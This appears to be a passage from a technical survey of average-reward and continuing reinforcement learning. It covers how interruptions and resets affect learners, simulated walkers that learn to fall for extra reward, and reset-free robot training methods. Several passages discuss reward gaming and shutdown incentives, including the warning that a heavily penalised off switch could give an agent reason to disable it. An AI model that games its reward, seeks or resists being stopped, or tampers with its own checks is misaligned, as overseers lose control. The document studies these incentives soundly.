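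The reward rate is harder to estimate when rewards and durations change over time. Shtossel and colleagues replace total reward over total time with a modified harmonic mean of the individual reward rates, which counts each action that earns nothing as a single zero, whatever its length. Suppose a robot alternates between carrying a box, which takes one step and earns a reward of 1, and being shut down, with each shutdown recorded as a separate action. If the shutdowns last a hundred steps instead of one, total reward over total time falls from 1/2 to 1/101, but the modified mean stays at 1/2. The modified mean is therefore a poor choice where the length of interruptions matters.

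A permanent off state is a problem for most of these methods. Differential Q-learning's proof assumes a communicating process, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, but a robot can never leave a permanent off state. Saha and colleagues assume that each policy has only one set of states where the agent can end up for good. This assumption fails if, under the same policy, the robot could end up either working forever or off forever. It can hold if every policy eventually ends in shutdown, but then every policy has an average reward of 0.

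In the off state the reward is 0 and the state never changes, so the error in the update rule is $-\bar R$ at every step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the rate estimate shrinks by 10% per step towards 0, and the robot learns nothing more about the warehouse.

The algorithms by Yu and Heidt do cover this case. Their basic method uses the map of possible transitions to find each region where the agent can stay forever and still move between all the states in the region. It uses RVI Q-learning to find the best rate of reward in each region. It then treats each region as a single choice between staying forever and leaving through one of the exits, and solves the resulting smaller problem with ordinary undiscounted Q-learning.

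The warehouse robot that runs a one-in-a-million risk of permanent shutdown outside cannot be sure of staying there, so outside is not one of these regions. The inside is one, with a reward rate of 0.6, and the off state is another, with a rate of 0. The method would therefore learn to stay inside and sort, which maximizes average reward.

### How an interruption reaches the rate estimate

The update rules also show what temporary interruptions do to a learner. Suppose the robot is carrying boxes outside in dry weather, and its rate estimate has settled at 1. Someone then makes it stand still for ten steps without reward.

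A moving average with $\beta = 0.1$ falls by 10% at each of these steps and ends at 0.35. It recovers when work resumes and falls to 0.35 again at the next shutdown. If the interruptions continue, it fluctuates around the robot's overall rate, idle time included.

When value errors update the rate estimate, the effect of a forced wait depends on what the software records. Suppose it records standing still as the action "wait", as Orseau and Armstrong's scheme requires, and that waiting starts with the same estimated value as carrying. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the error on the first step is −1, which lowers both the rate estimate and the value of waiting by 0.1. The errors shrink as the robot learns that waiting is a poor action. Once waiting is valued 1 below carrying, a forced wait produces no error and does not change the rate estimate.

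| Rate estimate | After the first ten-step shutdown | After another, following a full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Value errors, forced waits recorded as actions | 0.55 | 0.95 |

R-learning is affected even less, because it updates the reward rate only when the action taken had the highest estimated value. Once the estimated value of waiting drops below that of carrying, waiting no longer changes the rate.

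If the software instead records each forced stop as a carrying attempt that earned nothing, the interruptions become part of the environment. Learning from value errors then leads to the best rate available with interruptions, which in the rainy warehouse is 0.6, earned by staying inside.

The two approaches conflict when a learner combines them, recording forced actions as its own but estimating the reward rate with a moving average. In the rainy warehouse, the action values would then describe a robot that nobody interrupts and that earns 1 per step, while the moving average would be near 1/3. Without discounting, each carried box would produce a persistent error of about 2/3, so the values would keep growing. With reward centering at γ = 0.99, they would settle about 67 too high, which slows learning but doesn't change the ranking of actions.

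When actions differ in length, the same mismatch can change behaviour. Suppose the robot can choose between a one-step job with a reward of 1 and a four-step job with a reward of 3, and both leave it where it started. At the correct rate of 1 per step, subtracting the rate for each step leaves 0 for the short job and −1 for the long one. If interruptions have pulled the rate estimate down to 1/3, the results are about 0.67 and 1.67, so the robot picks the long job, although it yields only 0.75 per step. Leaving forced steps out of the moving average would remove most of this error.

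Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility theorems are for discounted reward, and the convergence theorem by Wan and colleagues provides part of an average-reward counterpart. Suppose the software records forced actions as the agent's own, and the agent ignores a fixed share of the calls to stop and keeps exploring at a fixed rate. Under the theorem's other conditions, differential Q-learning learns the values of the uninterrupted task, and the policy that picks the highest-valued actions earns the highest rate of reward possible without interruptions.

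But safe interruptibility also requires the probability of obeying to rise towards 1. In a doorway where an operator always forces the same action, the agent then takes that action more often than the others by a ratio that grows without limit, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A proof along these lines would need a convergence result that holds despite this imbalance.

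## Simulated walkers for which falling over can pay

Stopping the warehouse robot left it in the same place or a worse one, but a simulated walking robot that falls over usually ends up in a better place, because the software stands it up again and no time passes. In an episodic task the robot gains nothing from being stood up, since its score stops at the fall. Two studies from 2025 turned standard walking tasks into continuing ones, where reward after a fall counts, and many of the robots then fell more often and collected more reward.

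### The diving Hopper

Farrahi and Mahmood used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions somewhat random. Their continuing version records a fall as an ordinary transition to the standing position after the reset and subtracts a moving average from the rewards.

The one-legged Hopper's reward at each step is its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large motor commands, plus a constant 1 on every step except the one on which it falls. In most runs, continuing SAC had a higher average reward than episodic SAC. But it collected less than 1,000 points between resets, about what a Hopper gets by standing still until the usual 1,000-step time limit. The agent had learned to dive forward, fall and start again, because the Hopper moves faster in a dive than when hopping.

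To see why diving can yield more reward, suppose steady hopping gives a speed of 2, while a dive lasts 20 steps at an average speed of 3 and ends in a fall.

| | Steady hopping | Repeated diving |
|---|---|---|
| Total for an episode that ends at a fall or after 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 79 |
| Average reward if the task continues after a fall | 3 | 3.95 |
| The same, without the constant reward and with a charge of 500 per fall | 2 | −22 |

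The constant reward gives the agent a strong reason to stay upright in the episodic task, where a fall loses one point for every remaining step, but in the continuing task a fall loses only one point. A reward of 1 on every step except falls is the same as a reward of 1 on every step with a penalty of 1 per fall, and adding the same reward to every step there doesn't change which policy is best.

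Farrahi and Mahmood therefore removed the constant and subtracted 500 points per fall. In the example, any penalty above 20 would outweigh the gain from a dive, which is one extra point per step for 20 steps. With the new reward, continuing SAC did as well as episodic SAC when both were scored by the original reward. It also matched episodic SAC on the two-legged Walker2d with a penalty of 100, and on the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid with a penalty of 50. Its results depended less on the discount factor γ, especially when γ was close to 1.

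They took the idea of penalizing falls from Zhang and Ross's *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021), which subtracted 100 points per fall and let the robot continue from a random starting state. On the Humanoid, its average-reward algorithm earned 50% more reward than the discounted counterpart in test runs of up to 1,000 steps, and about ten times as much in runs of up to 10,000 steps. The diving Hopper shows that the penalty must be large enough to leave the underlying goal of the task unchanged, whereas Zhang and Ross wrote simply that it does not change the goal.

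### Twenty-one continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu ran a broader comparison, with 15 robot-control tasks and six Atari video games. The robot tasks come in three groups of five:

- **No resets.** The robots are the Swimmer, a Humanoid that has to stand up from the floor, an Ant with more flexible legs, and two arms called Reacher and Pusher.
- **Fixed resets.** HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker2d have to run forward. The software resets them when they fall or flip over, at a cost of 10 points.
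- **Agent-chosen resets.** The same five robots have to run forward, but the software resets them only when the agent asks.

The Atari games deduct 1 point for each lost life and restart when the player has none left. None of the 21 tasks has a time limit. On the robots, Wan and colleagues tested three off-policy algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) and one on-policy algorithm (PPO), with ten runs of three million steps for each combination. On the Atari games they tested SAC, PPO and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning.

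### What rare random resets do

None of the four algorithms learned to control the Swimmer, the standing-up Humanoid or the flexible Ant reasonably well in most runs. To test whether the lack of resets was the cause, Wan and colleagues made versions of these tasks that reset at random, with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per step. The table gives the improvement with the best of the three probabilities, as a percentage of the margin by which the original policy outperformed random actions.

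| | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| Humanoid standing up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Flexible Ant | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |
| Pusher | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reacher | n/a | 1% | 5% | 3% |

Reacher has no figure for DDPG because DDPG without resets did worse there than random actions. The largest percentages are partly due to how little the agents had learned without resets, and choosing the best of three probabilities favours the versions with resets. The gains on the first three robots are still large.

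These resets hardly change what the agent ought to do. If a reset occurs with probability $p$ whatever the agent does, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma(1-p)\,v(s') + \gamma p\,v(\text{start})\bigr].$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the best policy is the one that would be best without resets at the slightly lower discount factor $\gamma(1-p)$, which is 0.989 for γ = 0.99 and a reset probability of 1 in 1,000. The benefit must come mainly from the states the agent visits while it learns.

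Wan and colleagues plotted the states that agents visited in individual runs and found two ways in which random resets help. The Humanoid trained with DDPG spent long periods close to the floor, where it received little reward. It could have got up, but its exploration was too weak to discover how. A random reset moved it out of that position.

The Swimmer had the opposite problem. Without resets it visited a wider range of states, but it never settled on a good way to swim. The angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians over the first million steps, about eight full turns. The robot is in the same physical position after each full turn, but the network received a number it had not received before. Resets kept the angle close to its starting value.

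To test this explanation, Wan and colleagues converted every angle to its equivalent between −π and π and left out the resets. Performance improved by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. Much of the apparent need for resets on the Swimmer therefore came from how the software reported angles, which a designer could fix without changing the robot.

Farrahi and Mahmood also found weak exploration in a version of Reacher where the arm earns 100 points each time it touches a target. When the arm returned to its rest position every 50 steps, the agent learned the task. Without these returns, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm stood still or pressed against its joint limit for long periods. This was probably because the value network rated a few states far above the others, so the policy kept moving the arm towards them. Two changes restored the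 lost performance in simulation. One normalised the signals inside the value network, which is a standard technique. The other made the policy more random whenever the average reward over the last 100 steps had not improved.

On a real robot arm, only the extra randomness worked. The normalised version repeatedly triggered the arm's emergency stop. Farrahi and Mahmood report one run per method, so there is little real-world evidence.

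Random resets can also do harm. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) explains that when an agent is looking for a goal, a reset shortens the remaining path if the agent has strayed but lengthens it if the agent was getting close.

### Training past the fall

For the five robots with fixed resets, Wan and colleagues also trained agents on the episodic version, where only the reward up to the next reset counts. They then ran both kinds of policy in the continuing task for 10,000 steps. These are the results for SAC:

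| | Reward per step, continuing training | Reward per step, episodic training | Resets, continuing training | Resets, episodic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

The trade-off is clearest for the Humanoid. The policy from continuing training fell about once every 61 steps, while the policy from episodic training almost never fell. The penalty of 10 points per fall reduced the continuing policy's reward by 0.16 points per step, but even after that deduction it earned 1.85 points more per step than the episodic policy. The penalty would have had to exceed about 120 points per fall for the episodic policy to do better.

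The other algorithms mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was PPO on Walker2d, which earned 5.14 per step after episodic training and 4.52 after continuing training. In the Atari game Seaquest, DQN earned almost twice as much per step after continuing training as after episodic training. It also lost all its lives more often, about 25 times in 10,000 steps compared with about 11.

Whether the extra falls are a problem depends on the purpose of the training. Falling is a good way to earn reward if the software can stand the robot up without a penalty, but if the designer wants a policy for a real robot, the reward omits most of the harm a fall would do.

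### The price of a fall

Wan and colleagues repeated the training with penalties of 1 and 100 points per reset. The table shows the results for the Humanoid. The rewards shown exclude the penalty so that the columns are comparable.

| | Reward per step, charge of 1 | Reward per step, charge of 100 | Resets, charge of 1 | Resets, charge of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
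| TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
| DDPG | 7.76 | 7.47 | 337.8 | 75.6 |
| PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 201.7 | 111.8 |

With SAC, the higher penalty for falling removed 99% of the falls and barely changed the reward. The difference was 0.03 per step, or about 1.4 points for each fall avoided, which is well within the variation between runs.

TD3 earned more reward with the higher charge, even though the charge can only discourage falls that increase reward. A perfect learner could not have improved this way, because with no charge it would already have found the policy with the highest reward, and a charge of 1 would hardly alter its choice. So the agent trained with the low charge had settled on a poor policy. Wan and colleagues conclude that the reset charge partly describes the task and is partly a setting of the algorithm, which designers have to tune like any other.

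A higher penalty doesn't always help. On the Ant, raising it from 1 to 100 cut DDPG's reward per step from 7.13 to 4.60 and increased the number of resets from 21 to 29. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the Ant with an average-reward version of SAC. Performance varied widely with the penalty, and 10 was best. For the same robot, Farrahi and Mahmood used 50, and Zhang and Ross used 100.

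Hisaki and Ono's solution is to let the designer limit how often resets happen and have the algorithm find the price. If $f(\pi)$ is the share of steps that end in a reset and $\lambda$ is the current charge, the agent maximises

$$r(\pi) - \lambda f(\pi).$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when resets are more frequent than the limit and lowers it when they are less frequent. A limit such as one reset per 1,000 steps means the same thing in every task, whereas a reset penalty of 100 may be huge in one task and trivial in another. The designer still has to decide how many resets are acceptable.

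### Letting the agent decide when to reset

In the third group of tasks, a robot that falls stays on the ground until the agent resets it. Each action includes an extra number between 0 and 1, the probability of a reset at that step. In principle this should allow a higher reward, because the agent can skip unnecessary resets. But the agent must also learn to recognise when the robot cannot recover, and to handle the fallen positions that fixed resets would have removed.

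The extra number also makes exploration difficult. Off-policy algorithms usually begin by taking random actions, but choosing this number uniformly at random would reset the robot on half of all steps, so it would never get far from the start. Wan and colleagues therefore began with much lower reset probabilities, and tested smaller amounts of random variation for this number than for the motor commands. When they used SAC's usual target for randomness, the agent still reset very often at the end of training.

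In many cases the agents earned about as much as with fixed resets, and PPO did better on HalfCheetah and Ant. DDPG earned 13.15 per step on HalfCheetah, up from 11.47 with fixed resets, but it reset about 104 times in 10,000 steps instead of twice.

All four algorithms did considerably worse on the Humanoid. DDPG's policy reset the robot on almost a third of all steps and earned 4.10 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earn when resets are fixed. Wan and colleagues think the likely reason is the Humanoid's much larger range of possible states. Some of the learning curves were still rising when training ended, so longer training might narrow the gap.

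### High discount factors and shifted rewards

Later rewards matter in a continuing task, so a designer might raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999. If the Humanoid earns 8 points per step, this raises the constant part of every state's value from 800 to 8,000. Adding 100 to every reward at γ = 0.99 raises that constant part by 10,000. For an ideal learner, the higher γ should matter little and the added 100 should not matter at all, but both severely hurt performance in practice. The table gives the change in performance on the Humanoid with fixed resets, again relative to random actions, so a loss of more than 100% means the agent did worse than random.

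| | γ = 0.999, ordinary | γ = 0.999, centered | Rewards +100, ordinary | Rewards +100, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% | −106% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% | −132% | −8% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% | −114% | −3% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% | −46% | −2% |

Reward centering, which removes this constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, recovered almost all the performance lost to shifted rewards across the robot tasks. It recovered less of the loss from the higher discount factor. Naik and colleagues had found no loss of performance as γ approached 1 in their small tasks, but Wan and colleagues found large losses in some tasks without resets, even with centering. For example, the higher γ cut TD3's performance on the flexible Ant by 66%. No algorithm had solved that task even at γ = 0.99, and the longer horizon made it harder.

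Centering also helped under ordinary conditions. On the Humanoid with fixed resets, it roughly doubled the lead over random actions for DDPG and TD3 and raised it by 58% for SAC. SAC's average gain over all 15 robot tasks was 158%, but almost all of that comes from a 2,273% gain on the Swimmer, without which the average is 7%. Wan and colleagues report the best result over all settings, which slightly favours the centered versions because they had an extra setting to tune.

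They estimated the average reward from the explicit value error, the version that Rojas and Lee consider less stable in deep networks. This estimate still did better overall than a moving average of the rewards, which also worked surprisingly well even though theory does not support it for off-policy learning.

The Swimmer is an exception to the rule about γ. Raising γ to 0.999 improved TD3 and SAC on the Swimmer by about 700%. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues likewise found in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) that SAC can solve the Swimmer only if γ is carefully tuned. Hisaki and Ono's average-reward algorithm, which has no γ to tune, matched SAC at γ = 0.999 on the Swimmer. On every other robot they tested except HalfCheetah, it did at least as well as SAC at its best γ.

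### When a stop is worth seeking

The formula for the loss from an interruption in the warehouse also explains the falls. A Hopper about to hit the ground misses almost no reward during the stop and resumes in a much better state, so the total loss is negative, and the agent gains from the stop unless the penalty for it exceeds that gain.

The same could happen to the warehouse robot. In dry weather, being outside is worth one point more to it than being inside. If staff who stopped it indoors always set it down outside, and the stop took no time, each stop would save it the walk and give it a reason to get itself stopped. A penalty of one point per stop would make it indifferent, and a higher penalty would give it a reason to avoid being stopped. Too high a penalty may be harmless for a walking robot, but it is not harmless for an off switch, because the agent might try to disable the switch.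 Hisaki and Ono's limit on frequency has the same problem, since it penalises the agent whenever people stop it more often than planned.

Off-policy learning does not remove this incentive. SAC is off-policy, and it still learned to dive. Q-learning ignores interruptions that override the agent's actions, provided that the software records the forced actions. But a reset changes the robot's position, so the data contain a transition into a better state, and the agent learns to value whatever led there. One way to remove the incentive is to leave the reset out of the value updates, as the experiments in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* do. The agent then learns the values of a task without resets, and if it has fallen and cannot get up, those values correctly reflect that it would stay down.

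On a real machine, a reset also takes time, and that time can serve as the penalty. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around a track. After each crash, a separate controller backed it away from the wall. They compared three ways of recording a crash: as the end of the episode, as a transition with an instantaneous recovery, and as a transition that lasts as long as the recovery did. In the third version, the learner discounts the value of the state after recovery by a factor of $\gamma$ for every step since the crash.

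On the simulated copy of the laboratory track, driving on was worth about 26 points, and recovering from a crash took 38 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, counting those steps reduces the later value by about a third, or 8 points. Treating the crash as the end removes all 26 points. Either loss is in addition to an explicit penalty of at most 3 points at the track's speed limit. In the tests, each run ended at the first crash or after 500 steps.

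| How the learner counts a crash | Later value lost | Test runs ending in a crash | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the episode | about 26 | 70% | 53 |
| Instantaneous recovery | about 0 | 100% | 11 |
| Actual recovery time | about 8 | 50% | 47 |
| Actual recovery time, with reward centering | about 8 | 3% | 140 |

When recovery carried no penalty, the car drove too aggressively and crashed in every test run, on this track and on two others. Penalizing the recovery time raised the average score on all three tracks. But without reward centering, this scored no better than treating a crash as the end of the episode, so the best results depend on combining the two. The largest penalty did not produce the safest driving. Honda and colleagues found that the network could not represent the sudden drop in value just before a crash, so its estimates were wrong in the situations where accuracy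 mattered most.

The real car was trained once with each of two methods. In continuing test runs of 500 steps, the version with actual recovery times and centering averaged 2.0 metres per second and scored 68, while the version that treated crashes as the end of an episode averaged 1.4 and scored 4.

Discounting by elapsed time works less well for long interruptions. Honda and colleagues retrained small value networks on the same crashes with recoveries of different lengths. After a 30-step recovery, discounting should leave 74% of the later value, and the network's estimates retained 80%. After 640 steps, it should leave less than 1%, but the estimates retained 31%. An agent that relied on those estimates would greatly underestimate the loss from a long interruption.

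## Leave No Trace and robots that reset themselves

Honda and colleagues' car could keep driving after a crash because they had built a second controller to back it away from the wall. Most robots have no such controller. This hardly matters in a simulator, where a program can reset everything instantly. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that no program can set the state of a real environment, so restoring it takes physical action.

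Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, list the usual ways of restoring a robot's starting conditions: people, scripted movements, a second robot and purpose-built mechanisms. Scripts often fail, so someone still has to watch them. A robot hand that acts ten times per second would need about five and a half hours to train for 200,000 steps. If each attempt lasts 200 steps and a person needs half a minute to put everything back, the 1,000 resets add more than eight hours in which the robot collects no data.

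Reset-free learning is training in which people rarely or never return the world to its starting state between attempts. The robot trains in one long stream of experience, but researchers usually test it in episodes that begin from the original starting state, so behaviour that is ideal in a continuing task can fail the test. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated agent to catch a hanging ball in a cup, with a reward of 1 for every step the ball was in the cup. One version trained without any resets. Once this agent had caught the ball, it kept the ball in the cup and collected the maximum reward, which is ideal in a continuing task. But it got no more practice at catching, and failed when the test began with the ball hanging below the cup.

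### A forward policy, a reset policy and early aborts

Eysenbach and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task and earns the task's reward. The reset policy then earns reward for returning the world to something like its starting state, such as a walking robot standing upright near its starting point. Both learn off-policy, so each can use the other's experience.

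The reset policy's Q-function also serves as a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action that the forward policy has proposed, the algorithm looks up how good that action is for the reset policy. If

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) < Q_{\min},$$

the robot does not carry out the action, and the reset policy takes over. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. In the simplest case, the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, so its Q-value is the probability of getting back. A threshold of 0.4 then blocks any action that would leave less than a 40% chance of return.

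In the larger experiments, the reset reward was between 0 and 1 at every step and γ was 0.99, so values ranged from 0 to almost 100. Suppose the reset policy earns nothing on its way back and 1 per step once it arrives. A return that takes $k$ steps is then worth $100 \times 0.99^k$, so the robot can go up to 229 steps from home with a threshold of 10, but only 22 with a threshold of 80. Uncertainty lowers the value as distance does, so a 10% chance of an immediate return is also worth 10. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the robot can explore further.

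The check cannot prevent the first mistakes. As with the two locked doors in the opening section, the agent cannot learn that a state is dangerous until it has entered that state or a similar one. As a last resort, if the reset policy fails $N$ times in a row, the algorithm triggers a hard reset, in which a person restores the world by hand. A larger $N$ means fewer hard resets, but a robot that is stuck wastes more time before someone helps it.

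Q-values can also be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train 20 Q-functions from different random starting weights. Under an optimistic rule, the agent aborts only if all their estimates are below the threshold, and under a pessimistic rule, it aborts if any of them is. On a small grid, the agent explored efficiently only with the optimistic rule, but in the larger tasks the choice made little difference. Having several Q-functions mattered more. With just one, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

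### Results in simulation

All the experiments were simulated, so nobody had to perform a hard reset by hand. In three of the larger tasks, the agent could get stuck. A robot arm called the pusher could knock a puck out of reach, and two running robots, a cheetah and a walker, could fall off a cliff. These accidents did not end the episode, so the robot stayed stuck until a hard reset.

| Task | Change | Result |
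|---|---|---|
| Grid | Abort threshold raised from 0 to 0.4 | 78% fewer hard resets, with little effect on learning time |
| Pusher | Full method instead of a hard reset after every episode | Same final reward with half the hard resets, but slower learning |
| Pusher | Abort threshold raised to 80 | 33% fewer hard resets for nearly the same reward |
| Pusher | One attempt by the reset policy before each hard reset | 64% fewer hard resets than with one after every episode |
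| Pusher | Four attempts instead of one | A further 2.5-fold reduction, with less than 25% loss of reward |
| Cheetah | Full method instead of a hard reset after every episode | About a tenth of the hard resets and a higher final reward |
| Cheetah | More attempts by the reset policy | Almost no hard resets, with no loss of reward |

With four attempts, the pusher needed about one-seventh as many hard resets as under the usual method. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the cheetah earned more reward because the aborts kept it from wasting exploration time in places it could not leave.

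Early aborts can also make a hard task learnable. In one experiment, the forward policy pulled a peg out of a hole and the reset policy had to put it back. At first the algorithm aborted when the peg was barely out, so the reset policy had to move it only a short distance. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and the peg started further from the hole. This agent learned to insert the peg, but an agent that practised only insertion, always starting with the peg outside the hole, never learned to do it.

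The method treats every hard reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. It also requires a way to check whether a reset has worked, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a real robot's sensors.

### The agent interrupts itself

An early abort is an interruption that the agent imposes on itself. It almost fits Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme, with the reset policy as the interruption policy and θ equal to 1 because the agent obeys every call to stop. One difference is that the trigger depends on the action the agent proposes as well as on what has happened so far.

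Orseau and Armstrong kept θ below 1 so that the agent would eventually try every action everywhere. Leave No Trace drops this guarantee. While an action is blocked, the forward policy gets no experience of where the action leads and may keep proposing it. On one grid with two equally rewarding goals, one of them a trap, the algorithm repeatedly aborted on the square next to the trap. The aborts kept the agent out of the trap, but the equal rewards did not train the forward policy to prefer the other goal. Blocking also means that the agent may never discover a good policy that involves a step it cannot undo.

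When control passes from one policy to the other, the learner also has to decide whether the first policy's future value ends there. Earlier methods had no consistent answer, according to Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*. Suppose the learner treats a switch as termination, and a switch follows a step from state $s$ with probability $d(s)$. The average target for that step is then roughly

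$$r + \gamma\,\bigl(1-d(s)\bigr)\,V(s').$$

This is like the warehouse robot's risk of permanent shutdown, except that the risk varies from state to state. The forward policy would learn to avoid states where the reset policy often takes over, even if nothing bad happens there. Its values would also shift whenever the reset policy changed, because both policies affect where the switches occur. Patil and colleagues therefore keep counting value across a switch.

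Their own algorithm, RISC, tends to switch when the agent is confident of reaching its current goal, since it would learn little from more practice there. An early abort in Leave No Trace instead hands over control when the agent is unlikely to get back. RISC learns a score that equals $\gamma^k$ if the goal is $k$ steps away. The probability of a switch is this score times a factor that starts near 0 and approaches 1 as the attempt goes on. To limit needless switching, RISC also waits until an attempt has reached a minimum length.

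At γ = 0.99, an agent five steps from its goal has a score of 0.95, so late in an attempt it has about a 95% chance of switching. If the learner treated the switch as termination, it would lose about 95% of the value of being so close to the goal. In tests on four simulated robot tasks, performance dropped significantly when Patil and colleagues stopped counting value across switches, and modestly when they removed early switching. None of the tasks had traps, and Patil and colleagues warn that RISC may be poorly suited to tasks with traps because it explores aggressively.

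### Choosing where to start

A robot that always returns to the same starting state can experience too little variety. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target position. With exact object positions and a hand-written reward, the hand needed about 200,000 steps with resets and 500,000 without to reach a set level of performance during training. With camera images instead of positions, the hand needed 800,000 steps with resets and never reached that level without them.

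Even the agent that did well during reset-free training did badly in tests. The object spent most of its time near the target, so the agent had little practice moving it there from elsewhere. A reset policy that returns to one fixed state helps only partly, because the agent then learns to succeed only from a narrow range of starting states.

Zhu and colleagues' system, R3L, replaces the reset policy with a perturbation policy that earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights. The predictions are poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the prediction error can be used as the reward. The task policy and the perturbation policy take turns, and each attempt at the task begins wherever the perturbation policy left the object.

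They then tested this on a real robot hand that had to turn a valve or slide beads along a rod. A person first supplied 200 images of the finished task, which took less than an hour to collect, and the system learned its reward from them. The robot was then left unattended and learned one task in about 5 hours and the other in about 17. It succeeded from almost every starting position. Without the perturbation policy, it failed from most of them.

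Random novelty does not take account of what the agent needs to practise. VaPRL, the method from Sharma and colleagues, chooses starting states according to what the agent can already do. For a goal $g$, it looks through states from past experience or demonstrations and picks

$$C(g) = \arg\min_s \mathcal{X}_\rho(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(s,g) \ge \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{X}_\rho(s)$ is the distance from $s$ to the original starting states. In words, it picks the state closest to the original start from which the agent has a reasonable chance of reaching the goal. Suppose a robot has to close a door that is 60 degrees open, and its estimated value is 0.9 from 10 degrees, 0.6 from 30 and 0.2 from 60. With a threshold of 0.5, the next attempt starts at 30 degrees. The robot first moves the door there itself, using the same policy with a different goal. As it improves, the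 starting point moves back towards 60 degrees.

Sharma and colleagues tested VaPRL on three simulated tasks: moving a mug, closing a door, and picking up an object with a robot hand. It used fewer than 20 interventions in all, 500 to 1,000 times fewer than ordinary episodic training. The experimental design set these ratios. For the mug, for example, they reset the world every 200,000 steps during reset-free training and every 200 during episodic training, a ratio of 1,000. With so few resets, VaPRL matched episodic training on the door and did better on the mug. On the hardest task, picking up an object, it performed 2.5 times as well as the next best reset-free method.

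The agents also started with human demonstrations. For the mug and the door, these included three of each task and three of its reverse. Sharma and colleagues limit their claims to environments where the robot cannot get stuck, and suggest building walls around the workspace to keep objects within reach.

### Tasks that undo one another

In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2021) treat each step of recovering from a dropped object as a task for the robot to learn. Their robot, a four-fingered hand on an arm, has to turn a three-pronged object to a particular angle in its palm. If it drops the object, it practises pushing it back to the middle of the table, then picking it up, then flipping it into the palm. If the pick-up fails, it goes back to pushing.

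Each task has its own policy, reward and stored experience. The designers wrote what they call a task graph, which selects the next task at regular intervals based on the current state. The robot spends most of its early training pushing the object to the middle. As it gets better at this, it has more chances to practise picking the object up, and then the later tasks in the sequence. The method relies on success at one task producing a suitable starting state for the next.

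The real robot trained for about 60 hours without human intervention and then succeeded at turning the object about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, it learned to fit a pipe into a wall attachment in about 25 hours and succeeded over 60% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also compared their method with a single reset policy and a perturbation policy on two simulated tasks, inserting a light bulb and dunking a basketball. Agents trained with either alternative never reached the later stages.

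The result still depended on engineering. A motion-capture system tracked the object in the turning task, and a script positioned the arm for each pick-up. The designers also had to foresee the ways an attempt could fail and include a task for recovering from each.

### Automated resets in 2026

Recent systems use general-purpose AI models for some of this engineering. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, produce the reset routines by combining existing software for recognising objects, planning movements and gripping. People review the results. The agents also use a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. A reset can save time by starting the robot just before the hardest part of the task, for example with a pin already above its hole.

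Once training starts, the reset and checking routines stay fixed. The coding agents may change only the code that trains or defines the robot's policy, so they can't raise the measured success rate by loosening the check. If the robot breaches a safety limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the robot resets automatically.

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on real tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins and cutting a cable tie. Each attempt could include up to eight tries, so this figure measures recovery from mistakes as well as precision. Using eight robots instead of one cut learning time from about five hours to two on the block task, and from more than 90 minutes to about 40 on the pin task. All three coding agents they compared solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

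A routine written in advance takes little compute to run but covers only the situations its author foresaw. Dong and colleagues contrast ENPIRE with HALTER, in which a language model plans each reset from a record of how the objects were originally arranged. HALTER can handle unexpected arrangements, but it has to call the model for every reset and requests human help when its checks fail.

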